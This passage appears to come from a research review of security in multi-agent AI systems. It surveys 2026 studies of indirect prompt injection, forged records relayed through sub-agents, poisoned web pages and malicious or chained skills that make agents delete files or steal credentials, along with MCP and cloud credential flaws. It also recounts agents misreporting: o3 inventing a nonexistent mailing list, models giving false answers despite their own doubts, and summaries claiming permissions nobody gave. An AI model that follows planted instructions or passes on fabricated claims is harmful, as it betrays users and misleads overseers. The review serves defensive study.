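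In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), eight of nine combinations of model and agent software refused every plainly malicious goal. Indirect attacks, delivered through material the agents handled, still succeeded 4% of the time against Claude Opus, 36% against GPT-5.4 and 60% against Gemini 3 Pro. The automated attacker repeatedly settled on official-sounding language, such as compliance rules and internal memos. This fits the finding that harmful requests work better when they look like routine business.

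Agents may follow planted instructions that don't use official language. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, planted file-deletion instructions in agents' stored memory. In one test, all ten models deleted files in response to a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority.

A harmful request can also be split into harmless parts. In an experiment from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), several students' agents each asked a professor's agent when the professor was free on one day of the week. No single request gave the professor's agent much reason to refuse. In every run, it answered and named the events on the calendar, so an adversary could piece together the whole week. Another attack, which tried to lure a target to a gathering while hiding who was behind the invitation, failed more often, sometimes because the instigator's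 own agent refused to send the request.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested orchestrators that received dangerous advice from one sub-agent and a contradiction from another. Across 16 systems, the orchestrator acted on the dangerous advice in an average of 72% of cases. The rate was 49% with GPT-5.6 Sol in one agent program and 92% with Kimi K3. Kimi K3 still caused less harm than most of the others, so an evaluation that measured only the final harm would have missed how often the orchestrator followed the wrong sub-agent.

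Whether a model accepts something can also depend on the kind of agent that passes it on. According to *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected a false claim in a message from a peer agent but accepted it as the result of a sub-agent's work. This result concerns claims rather than requests, but it suggests that models don't simply trust whatever other agents tell them.

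### From laboratory rates to deployed systems

Han found that 27% of attacks succeeded, but the attacker already had a valid login in every run, so this figure doesn't measure the chance that a company using similar agents will suffer a breach. If the manufacturer's supplier had a 2% chance of losing control of its agent in a given year, and the attacker then made one attempt with a 27% chance of success, the annual risk from that route would be about 0.5%. The 2% is an assumption, and for most companies nobody knows the real figure.

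An average can also hide large differences between systems. If every system fails 27% of the time, repeated attempts help an attacker a lot. But if 27% of systems always fail and the rest never do, ten attempts are no better than one. Han's results fall between these extremes, with some combinations failing in every run of an attack and others in none.

An attack's measured success rate can change more than tenfold depending on what counts as a success. Leong ran 14,294 trials in which a planted instruction could lead an agent to delete a protected folder. The average success rate was 1.2% when counting only commands that named the folder's location, 12.9% when also counting commands to delete a larger folder that contained it, and 20.2% when counting every deletion command. The lowest figure follows the rule Leong set in advance, but the 12.9% figure better measures the risk to the protected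 files.

Permissions can make a deployed system safer than the test version. Han's agents accepted any task from anyone who could log in, whereas a company could restrict outside agents to a few harmless kinds of request. Han therefore describes the results as an upper limit for systems without such restrictions. But the attack followed a fixed script that Han did not design to succeed as often as possible, so a real attacker who adapted to the agent's replies might do better.

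Comparisons within one experiment are usually more informative than the rates themselves. Replacing Hermes's warning, or telling an executor to judge a task independently, changed the result with the same model. The size of these effects may differ with another model or program. Liu and colleagues recommend testing the planner and executor that a company intends to use together, because neither one's behaviour alone predicted how the pair would behave.

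## Experiments on reports passed between agents

Agents find it harder to check a report than to refuse an instruction, because reports rarely include the evidence behind them. To study this, researchers insert a false claim at one point in a chain of agents and count how often the final answer repeats it.

### A forged record and four readers

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby gave agents a store of files and 180 questions about a fictional world, each with two possible answers. A genuine record in the store settled each question. They then added forged records that supported the wrong answer. Each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had, two flaws that a careful reader could notice.

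They ran the tests in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and in a short program of their own called the reference harness. They compared up to four arrangements. In two, either the orchestrator or a cheaper, weaker model searched the files and answered alone. In the other two, the orchestrator had to delegate the search to a sub-agent and answer from its report. The sub-agent was either the weaker model or the same model as the orchestrator. The table shows how often each arrangement gave the forged answer to a question that the agent had answered correctly without the forgery.

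| Test | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | With a weaker sub-agent | With an equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 of 180 | 22 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 of 180 | 136 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 of 180 | 58 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Reference harness, repetition | 0 of 540 | Not tested | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

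The archivist's note was a signed comment claiming that people had misread the genuine record. Repetition used several later sources that all gave the false answer. The stacked forgery combined the note and the repeated sources with a correction notice, for a total of five forged documents in a store of 35 files.

In the stacked test, Claude Opus 5 gave the forged answer once in 180 questions (0.6%) when it searched the files itself, and 75 times (42%) when it relied on Claude Haiku 4.5 to search them. The rise occurred because Haiku missed forgeries that Opus 5 would have caught. Delegation alone doesn't explain it, since Opus 5 made no errors when its sub-agent was also Opus 5. Delegating to Haiku also caused no errors when the files contained no forgeries.

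These figures don't fully support the paper's title. With the archivist's note, Opus 5 and Haiku together did about as badly as Haiku alone (20 errors against 22). With the stacked forgery, they did much better than Haiku alone (75 against 136), though far worse than Opus 5 alone. Haiku's errors when working alone also barely predicted the pair's. The pair failed on 42% of the questions Haiku had got wrong alone and 41% of those it had got right. A company therefore couldn't test the sub-agent separately to find out which reports would mislead its orchestrator.

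The test also forced the orchestrators to delegate. The researchers removed Opus 5's file tools and told the Codex orchestrator to leave the reading to its sub-agent. In ordinary use, either orchestrator could have opened the files itself. The 42% error rate therefore applies to Opus 5 when it sees only Haiku's report, not to Claude Code in general. The weak readers in the reference harness included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which few companies would choose today.

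### What the summary left out

Using Claude Code, the researchers could read the reports that Haiku sent back. When Opus 5 read the stacked forgery itself, it pointed out the missing catalogue details in all 180 cases, but Haiku's summaries included that warning in only 96.

The missing warnings seem to have led to more wrong answers. Of the 84 reports without a warning, 54 led to a wrong answer (64%), compared with 21 of the 96 reports that had one (22%). Even with the warning, the orchestrator's error rate was far above the 0.6% recorded when Opus 5 read the files itself. With the archivist's note, Haiku left out the warning more often, in 125 cases, but the error rate did not clearly change. Wang and Mannby therefore treat the link between missing warnings and wrong answers as only a correlation.

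The paper suggests that delegation also removes the occasion to check. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns using tools when it searched the stacked store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The paper does not test this explanation, which would require forcing or forbidding a check of the original record while keeping the delegation the same.

The same loss could easily occur in the manufacturer's payment system. The invoice-reading agent returns a supplier, an amount, a due date and a bank account. Its report has no field for an odd sender address or a sudden tone of urgency, so the orchestrator doesn't receive these signs even if it would recognise them.

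### Where delegation made little difference

Some forgeries fooled the orchestrator even when it read the files itself. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 cases when it read the files alone, and in all 180 when it delegated. Opus 5 accepted the notice 31 times alone and 128 times when it delegated. After the notice's two flaws were removed, Opus 5 accepted it 175 times alone and 173 times through Haiku, so reading the files itself no longer helped.

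The paper's figure of only two errors in 1,080 trials by orchestrators working alone excludes these more convincing forgeries. Delegation is dangerous when forgeries are moderately convincing, with flaws that the stronger model would notice but the weaker one misses.

Other attacks failed with or without a sub-agent. Repetition never fooled Codex, and the agents resisted prompt injection wherever the researchers tried it. The successful forgeries contained no instructions and looked like ordinary records.

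The attack also failed in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with one text search, but it worked in an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive. In those three small tests, there were 32 errors in 60 cases with delegation and none in 59 when the orchestrator read the files itself. Checking a supplier's bank details is probably more like checking the archive than the code, because the company's files may contain no evidence that a new account is false.

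All these rates are approximate. When the researchers repeated a measurement on the same fact, the two results disagreed 13% of the time.

### Repeating another agent's error

Wang and Mannby also simulated a chain of three agents. An attacker argued for the wrong answer to a worker. The worker then wrote a report for an aggregator, which gave the final answer without seeing the attack or the original record. The attacker fooled the worker in 757 runs, and the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of them. The five models used as aggregators included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a strong model at the end of the chain offered almost no protection.

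The aggregators had to choose between two answers, and the only evidence they had favoured one of them, so their errors don't show that they were gullible. Giving them the original record as well protected the final answer. They then made no errors in 780 runs, even though the attacker still fooled the workers. They also made none when the worker was honest.

A further test with 13 models supports this. When the models could see the original source, 12 of them never gave up a correct answer, even under the strongest attack, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up half of its correct answers. Without the source, an unsupported claim from a supposed expert changed Haiku's answer in 168 of 180 cases and GPT-5.5's in 20.

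Defences other than quoting the source also worked. In a real coding agent, the attack succeeded in 15 of 40 runs without a defence, in 3 of 40 when a verifier required the sub-agent to quote the original record, and in 1 of 40 when the verifier was told only that the files might be unreliable. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be due to chance, but so few runs could also miss a real difference. In another 40 runs, the orchestrator was instructed to read the record itself and made no errors.

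Making agents more suspicious is easy, but these results measure only wrong answers under attack, not how often a suspicious agent would reject a genuine correction, such as a real change of bank. As a more specific remedy, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes linking each claim in a summary to its original evidence and recording which decisions that source may influence. For example, if a manager approves sending a report to one recipient, an agent's summary of the approval should keep that limit. These links are difficult to keep intact when an agent merges claims from several sources.

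### Ten agents, three of them checking

Adding reviewers helped little in a pipeline that Bappy, Hossain and colleagues attacked 1,080 times. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports the results. Ten agents planned a task, researched it, wrote code and summarised the result. A reviewer, a critic and a validator checked the work. All ten ran on the same model, either GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5.

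The attacks used hostile web content, false reports and approvals, false signals that the task was complete, and impostor agents. Average success rates ranged from 61% to 86%. Hostile web content typically passed through four to six handovers before reaching the final output. Once an attack had succeeded, the pipeline recovered the correct result at most 22% of the time. The reviewers were not independent, because they ran on the same model as the agents they were checking and mostly worked from those agents' messages.

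The paper's ranking of the attacks is unreliable. The paper ranks hostile web content as the most effective, although the printed success rates for it (61% to 72%) are the lowest of the four. The definition of success also differed between attacks. A web content attack succeeded if it passed two handovers without a warning, while a false completion signal succeeded if the agents carried out less than half of the plan.

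Bappy and colleagues conclude that the structure of a pipeline determines its vulnerability and that the choice of model matters little. Their three models gave similar results, but Wang and Mannby cut the errors from 75 to none by replacing Haiku with Opus 5 without changing the structure. A narrower and safer conclusion is that changing every agent's model at once may help little if none of the agents can see the evidence.

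### One sentence on a public page

The forged files in these tests were artificial, but some agents read pages that anyone can edit. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied the open research systems STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Agents in these systems search the web, collect findings and write a report with citations. Many of their searches on related questions returned the same few pages from sites such as Reddit.

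The researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to one of the pages, without changing the live web. The altered text reached Co-STORM 60.6% of the time, and when it did, the report named the invented product or business 50.6% of the time. Overall, 30.7% of Co-STORM's reports named it, compared with 22% for OmniThink and 37% for STORM.

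One report recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin alongside real ones, and cited the altered Reddit page the same way as its other sources. Unlike Haiku's summaries, it kept a link to the source, but readers could not tell from the report that the recommendation was based on one anonymous comment.

The problem persisted on longer pages. When the systems read whole discussion threads, the false text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of the reports exposed to it still included the invented name. The plausibility of the false text seemed to matter more than its share of the retrieved text. The systems often recommended a fictional roadside-assistance company but seldom an unknown cryptocurrency.

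After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the forums' pages. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack with 460 questions about supplements. Co-STORM's reports named a nonexistent compound for 46 of the questions (10%).

All three systems ran on GPT-4o mini, which is well behind current models. The researchers did not attack commercial systems, because that would have meant publishing false information. They found that 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports pointed to user-generated content, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's system, so Gemini may be much more exposed to such attacks.

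Filters that flag strange wording would not have helped, because the false text read more smoothly than ordinary posts. Blocking sites with user-generated content would stop this attack but would also remove the honest advice on them.

### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents sometimes repeat a false claim from a report even when they can answer correctly without it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to summarise papers and novels using a sub-agent's five-sentence summaries, some of which contained a false claim. For example, one altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need* said the paper's system used a technique other than attention. The models repeated such claims in 40% of cases, and in 27% of the cases where they had answered correctly without the sub-agent.

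The agents relied on sub-agents much more heavily when answering questions about long documents. They adopted the false claim in 95% of cases, including 92% of those they could answer correctly on their own. Across the tests, which also covered web search and calculations, some models' written reasoning contained doubts about a result and even the right answer, but the models still gave the user the false answer and rarely mentioned the conflict.

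It is less clear whether models trust sub-agents more than other sources. Wang and Mannby found that models accepted a forged report 85% of the time when it arrived as a sub-agent's result and 46% when the same text came as a message from a peer. But Yang and colleagues found that models adopted false summaries at similar rates whether they came from a sub-agent, from the user or as background text. The studies used different models and tasks, so how much the source matters probably depends on both.

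Consulting several sub-agents doesn't reliably protect an orchestrator from bad advice either. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* reports tests in which the orchestrator consulted four sub-agents, one of which gave dangerous advice. A safer answer was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, it obtained the dangerous advice nearly three times as often, which suggests that a familiar label can mislead an orchestrator.

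### Teams that check less

Dividing a job among agents can also mean that none of them looks at the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders. The single agent and the team each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

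With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model performs alone therefore doesn't predict how a team of its copies will behave.

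The coders worked on separate parts of the program. The team was less likely than the single agent to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, or to try to fix the fault after discovering it. Some agents treated the problem as another agent's job or argued that it didn't need fixing. This is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders.

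Averaged over the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. When the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points, a reduction of 84%. That figure may overstate the effect of these behaviours, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random. The model that labelled the behaviours also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance.

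Reviews by other agents did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's average score by 32 points, to slightly above the single agent's. On the news task, it closed about two-thirds of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

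### A contact list that never existed

False reports can arise without an attacker. In the AI Village, a project of AI Digest, several models work together with their own computers and a group chat. In 2025 they were organising a public event when OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name.

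Four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, and produced one made up of the agents themselves and the project's help desk. The other agents tended to take o3's claims at face value and write them into their memories. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, quotes an organiser who gave the agents a similar explanation for some sign-up responses they believed they had lost.

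By then the list appeared in several memories, which looked like independent confirmation but all traced back to o3, the double counting that Jøsang warned about. The models were early and the damage was slight, since 23 people still came to the event. But Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the same weakness in later work at the AI Village. Agents can often catch a mistake during a session by checking their logs, but after enough rounds of summarising, the next agent sees only the conclusion.

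A single agent can mislead itself in this way when it runs out of room for its history and continues from its own summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines summaries that state permissions or requirements which the record contradicts. An agent that continues from such a summary may believe that somebody approved an action when nobody did. In the paper's main tests, one small model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote 27 of the 30 summaries that claimed an unsupported permission, so the problem may be much rarer in stronger models.

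Bappy and colleagues found related faults in 147 recorded runs of agents doing ordinary research and programming tasks. In one run, an agent attributed its conclusion to an investigation by its search agent, but the search agent never ran. People had labelled 836 errors in these runs, and the researchers judged that an attacker could deliberately trigger 452 of them. All 147 runs had nevertheless received a perfect security score. That score may be fair, since nobody was attacking, but it did not reflect that the agents were passing on findings without evidence.

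## Audits of shared tools, skills and inherited credentials

Researchers built most of the agent systems in those experiments, and a company might have set them up differently. Audits of software in use can show how much authority an agent inherits by default and who can influence how the agent uses that authority.

### What agent frameworks limit by default

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined three popular software frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorisation rules. They assumed that an attacker had taken full control of an agent's model, and asked what would stop the agent from going beyond its task. The attacks they considered included stealing a token to use elsewhere and taking over a sub-agent that has more authority than it needs.

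They found no built-in limits on delegated authority in the three frameworks. If a hijacked agent calls a tool that its task doesn't require, the framework runs the tool unless the developer has added a check. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, but a company that relies on the defaults gets no help in avoiding the shared-token case.

MCP's rules restrict each token to one server and allow it to expire quickly, but they don't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

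| System | How Dantuluri and Sundi examined it | Built-in limits |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran the code, with a script in place of the model | None |
| CrewAI | Read the code | None |
| AutoGen | Read the code | None |
| MCP authorisation rules, July 2026 | Read the specification | Partial |

Replacing the model with a script was a reasonable way to test what happens after a hijacking, but it means the test can't show how often hijackings succeed. Reading a specification shows what a correct server should do, but many servers may not follow it. MCP is also scored inconsistently, with partial credit for revoking authority in one table and none in another.

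The paper includes a demonstration in which a "default" agent system fails against every attack. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote that system and gave it one broad token and no outside check, so its failure follows from the design and is weak evidence about other people's software. They also work for VotalAI, which sells access control for agents, and they propose an authorisation broker as the remedy. They therefore have an interest in finding a gap, although anyone can check their claims about the frameworks against the public code.

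A separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which they cite, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits. None of the three checked the details of each tool call by default. In the invoice example, such a toolkit might confirm that the payment agent is allowed to use the payment tool but not check whether it is allowed to send this amount to this account.

### What MCP servers ask of a caller

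Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best count of how deployed servers handle credentials in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They found possible MCP servers using search engines that index internet-connected machines, then contacted each one and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers.

| What a caller needs | Servers | Share |
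|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.6% |
| A fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.0% |
| An OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.5% |

The 40.6% figure somewhat overstates the danger. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, which let any caller search more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. The count also leaves out servers behind company firewalls, which could be better or worse protected.

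*Exposed by Design* (2026) found authentication deficiencies in 380 of 414 MCP servers (92%) in July 2026. That category covers servers without OAuth, some of which may have required another kind of login. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 70%. Neither sample represents all MCP servers, since both include only servers the researchers could find and reach.

OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues closely tested 119 OAuth servers and confirmed at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, was in how programs register. Many MCP servers let any program register automatically, because nobody could enter every desktop app and coding tool by hand. But these 114 also let the program name any web address to receive the result of a user's approval. An attacker could register their own address and send someone a link to the real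 service's consent page. If that person clicked "Allow", the service would send the authorisation to the attacker. On 72 servers, the consent page didn't show where the authorisation would go.

The researchers could test only servers that allowed automatic registration. The 119 make up just 5% of the OAuth servers they found, so the result doesn't show that every OAuth server has a flaw. An earlier study of ordinary OAuth services, which Zhou and colleagues cite, found that 97 of 100 providers also left at least one known threat unaddressed.

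Of the 119 tested servers, 81 (68%) extended the chain by logging in to an outside service themselves. For example, an MCP server for the note-taking service Notion accepts one token from the agent and uses another to reach the user's Notion account. Both logins need the same protection, but 12 servers required a one-time proof of the program's identity when the agent logged in and omitted it from their own login to the outside service. In all, 18 servers had flaws in how they connected the two logins, far fewer than had flaws in registration.

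Nobody seems to have published a comparable academic count for agents inside companies, and the evidence is mostly descriptive. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes organisations that share one token or key among all their employees. The logs then record every action under the same identity, so an investigator can't tell who was responsible. Replacing the token means changing every employee's settings, which gives the company a reason to delay, and slow replacement made the stolen Trivy and LiteLLM credentials so useful.

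Some developers also publish their keys by accident. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found working keys to paid AI services in the code of public MCP servers, including one that handles Excel files. Anyone who read the code could use those services at the key owner's expense.

A server can also fail to distinguish between its callers. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that MCP servers commonly keep an earlier authorisation and apply it to later requests, whoever makes them. On such a server, the manufacturer's invoice-reading agent might be able to use access that the finance manager had approved only for the payment agent.

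### Cloud permissions that an agent inherits

Cloud services can avoid fixed keys by giving a program a role, a set of permissions that comes with temporary credentials. The credentials soon expire, but until then any code running in the same environment may be able to use them.

*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes a vulnerability in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. Its developer kit includes a helper that installs software in the sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent runs code. Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, found that a specially written package name could pass the helper's check and run as a command. If the customer had attached a role to the sandbox, the command could obtain that role's credentials. Amazon tightened the check in April 2026, Garcia got around the new check, and Amazon released a further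 fix in July.

The sandbox worked as designed, but the credentials were available inside it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), told customers who couldn't upgrade not to give the helper any untrusted or model-generated text. This is sound advice, but it defeats much of the purpose of letting an agent choose its own software.

In Garcia's case, the damage depended on which role the customer had attached. A more serious finding the following month involved a default role. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Zenity showed that anyone who could chat with one public AgentCore agent could obtain its credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including their source code, private conversations, memory and stored keys.

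Amazon had made the first step harder in February and, according to Zenity, narrowed the default role between June and the end of September. Amazon doesn't consider the matter a vulnerability. A customer who ran a public help agent and an internal finance agent in the same account might well disagree, because the help agent could have reached the finance agent. Security companies demonstrated that both attack paths existed, but their findings don't show that a criminal used either one.

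### How a skill comes to act for the user

An attacker doesn't need to steal an agent's credentials if they can tell the agent what to do, for example by writing a skill. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 11 open-source agents handle skills.

OpenClaw tells its agent to read and follow the installed skill that matches the task. In one test, the user only asked the agent to use a skill and follow its instructions. The skill's list of inputs included a command, and the agent ran it on the user's machine. Nothing had checked the skill's text before the agent ran the command. The command was harmless, but a malicious one could have done anything the user had authorised the agent to do. The agent was a confused deputy, and the skill's author had the same role as the user in Hardy's Tymshare example.

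The researchers searched the 11 agents' source code for routes by which a skill's text could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. They found 1,566 routes and wrote skills to test them, putting a distinctive marker in each skill. They counted a route as a flaw only if the marker reached the operation and the harmful effect occurred. They found 104 flaws, at least one in every agent. Of these, 49 let a skill run commands, 27 disclosed files and 22 changed files.

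Some developers might not consider all 104 to be flaws. People expect an ordinary program to run commands when they install it, and they could expect the same of a skill. Wang and colleagues apply a stricter rule, under which a skill's text may trigger a sensitive operation only if the software has validated the text for that operation, the user has agreed to that kind of use, or the software can still identify the text as coming from a skill when it decides whether to proceed. This rule seems reasonable because a skill looks like a page of instructions, and a user may not realise that installing one is like installing a program.

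The main tests used permissive settings, with nobody present to approve actions. The researchers then repeated the applicable attacks under the strictest settings that could work without a person. Eight agents had such settings, which applied to 89 of the flaws, and 31 of those 89 attacks (35%) still succeeded. Some succeeded because the agent reached the operation by a route that bypassed the settings, and others because the settings didn't cover that kind of operation. OpenClaw also has an option that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill, so they run without the user's approval.

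All 104 attacks had succeeded once as skills, but only 33 worked when the researchers pasted each skill's instructions into an ordinary user message. The rest failed because the agents took a different route or passed different values to a tool, without explicitly refusing. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because agents don't behave identically every time and some attacks would probably have failed if the researchers had run the skills again.

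Wang and colleagues also installed 633 published skills on compatible agents. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25%), text from the skill travelled along one of the vulnerable routes. Useful skills often rely on the same routes an attacker would use, so the 25% is not a measure of how many skills were malicious, and developers can't simply close the routes. The researchers turned 15 of these skills into complete attacks with small edits, and some of these attacks stole credentials. All the tests used one inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger model might follow fewer of the malicious instructions.

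### An instruction split across several skills

An attacker can split a harmful instruction across several skills, so a reviewer who checks each skill separately may miss it. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of some files and wants to keep the originals. One skill tells the agent to record that the summary is finished and that an original file is approved for deletion. A later skill tells the agent to act on that record. The agent deletes the file and still delivers the summary.

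The researchers tested four kinds of harmful action on six models, with 115 attempts per model. The chains succeeded in 512 of 690 attempts (74%). They then compared the full chain with three other versions on two of the models. These are the success rates on GPT-5.4, in percent:

| Version | All four actions | Sending data out | Running an outside program | Deleting a file | Writing false content |
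|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 84.3 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 84.0 | 90.3 |
| Full chain, but the record denies approval | 27.0 | 13.3 | 37.9 | 16.0 | 38.7 |
| Everything in one skill | 17.4 | 20.0 | 0 | 56.0 | 0 |
| Harmful goal stated directly in one skill | 3.5 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the same pattern, with 75.7% for the full chain, 10.4% for the single skill and 3.5% for the direct statement.

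Splitting the attack across skills hides it partly because no single skill has to contain the whole plan. It is normal for an agent to keep a progress record and read it before the next step. When the agent reaches the harmful step, the false approval appears next to a true statement about its own work, in a file the agent wrote. In effect, the agent has relayed a claim to itself and lost track of where it came from.

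The paper also gives a mathematical reason. Suppose the agent decides whether to delete the file by looking only at the record. It can make two mistakes: allowing a deletion that the user prohibited, or refusing one that the user permitted. For any way of deciding,

rate of wrongly allowing + rate of wrongly refusing ≥ 1 − D

where D measures how different the records look in the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the attacker's record looks the same whatever the user said, D is 0 and the two error rates must add up to at least 100%. An agent that always refuses will never delete a protected file, but it will also refuse every legitimate deletion. If it decides by tossing a coin, it will be wrong half the time in each case. Rereading the record or checking that nobody has altered it doesn't help.

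The solution is to consult the user's original request, which the record can't change. Dong and colleagues tried telling GPT-5.4 to check files produced by skills against that request. The attack's success rate fell only to 59.1%, and on tasks with no attack, the agent's work passed 56.3% of checks, down from 86.7%. The model still made the decision, so the experiment tested a more suspicious agent rather than an outside control.

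Splitting the attack across skills may not account for the whole gap between 84.3% and 17.4%. The single-skill version also kept its intermediate notes in memory instead of in a file. And the researchers had revised the full chain through trial runs, so an attacker who put similar effort into a single skill might do better than 17.4%. One skill was enough to delete a file in 56% of attempts.

Adding skills didn't always help the attacker: on GPT-5.4, a fifth skill with no function cut the success rate for writing false content from 90.3% to 45.2%. The attacker also had to know roughly what the user would ask for and get several skills onto the same machine. The 84.3% success rate therefore applies only once the skills are available to the agent, and a given company's chance of suffering such an attack is much lower.

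A user might not notice a successful attack. On GPT-5.4, the share of checks passed on the original task changed by an average of only 2.6 percentage points. Another chain made agents repeat work they had already finished. With it, Kimi K2.6 used an average of 36 times as much text per task as usual but still passed 77% of the checks, the same share as without the attack, so a company might learn of the problem from its bill.

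### Skills that turn malicious after publication

Criminals began using skill registries soon after the registries appeared. OpenSourceMalware found 386 malicious skills published on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, between 31 January and 2 February 2026. The attackers disguised the skills as cryptocurrency trading tools and tried to persuade users to run commands that stole passwords and keys. All the skills communicated with the same server, which suggests a single operation.

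Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an estimate by the antivirus company Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious. This is a share of the skills on offer, not of installations, so one attacker can raise it considerably by publishing many malicious skills.

A later campaign shows why checking a skill once isn't enough. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to 2 July 2026, when an attacker copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and posted it under a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. They were still identical to the genuine ones, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong. The attacker altered them on 11 July, after they had begun to collect installs and a reputation.

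The attacker put the new instruction in a separate set-up guide, which told the agent to download and run a program that collected credentials. The main skill files described legitimate work and sent the agent to the guide only if Paperclip wasn't already running. Skills normally load some instructions only when needed, so a separate guide looked ordinary. Someone who read only the main files would have missed the attack.

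The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the altered skills stayed up for 22 days. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, but copies may remain on users' machines.

By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for this group of skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* calls them downloads in its headline and notes that they weren't unique users. The number of separate installations may also be much smaller. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six skills together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. The counters had apparently risen together, as they would if people or automated systems installed the whole set at once. Individual skills later showed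 nearly 300,000 installs each, so 1.7 million could represent about 300,000 installations of the set. One person or build system could account for many of those.

Installing a skill also didn't necessarily mean losing credentials. Until 30 July, the agent generally had to follow the guide or run the altered software before credentials could be stolen. That day, the attacker added a program that could start automatically during Paperclip's installation. Zenity doesn't know how many people lost anything.

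An MCP server can change in the same way. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial package for sending email through the Postmark service, had begun secretly copying every message to an outside address after earlier versions had worked normally. Users had authorised the tool to send email, so narrower permissions would have helped only if they had limited the recipients.

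### The poisoned Agent Framework releases

Attackers can also use a publisher's real name. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework on PyPI. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that they were available for about 55 minutes in total. As in the March attack on LiteLLM, the malicious code ran whenever Python started. Microsoft's public code had no matching release, which suggests that the attacker uploaded the package directly, but nobody has confirmed how.

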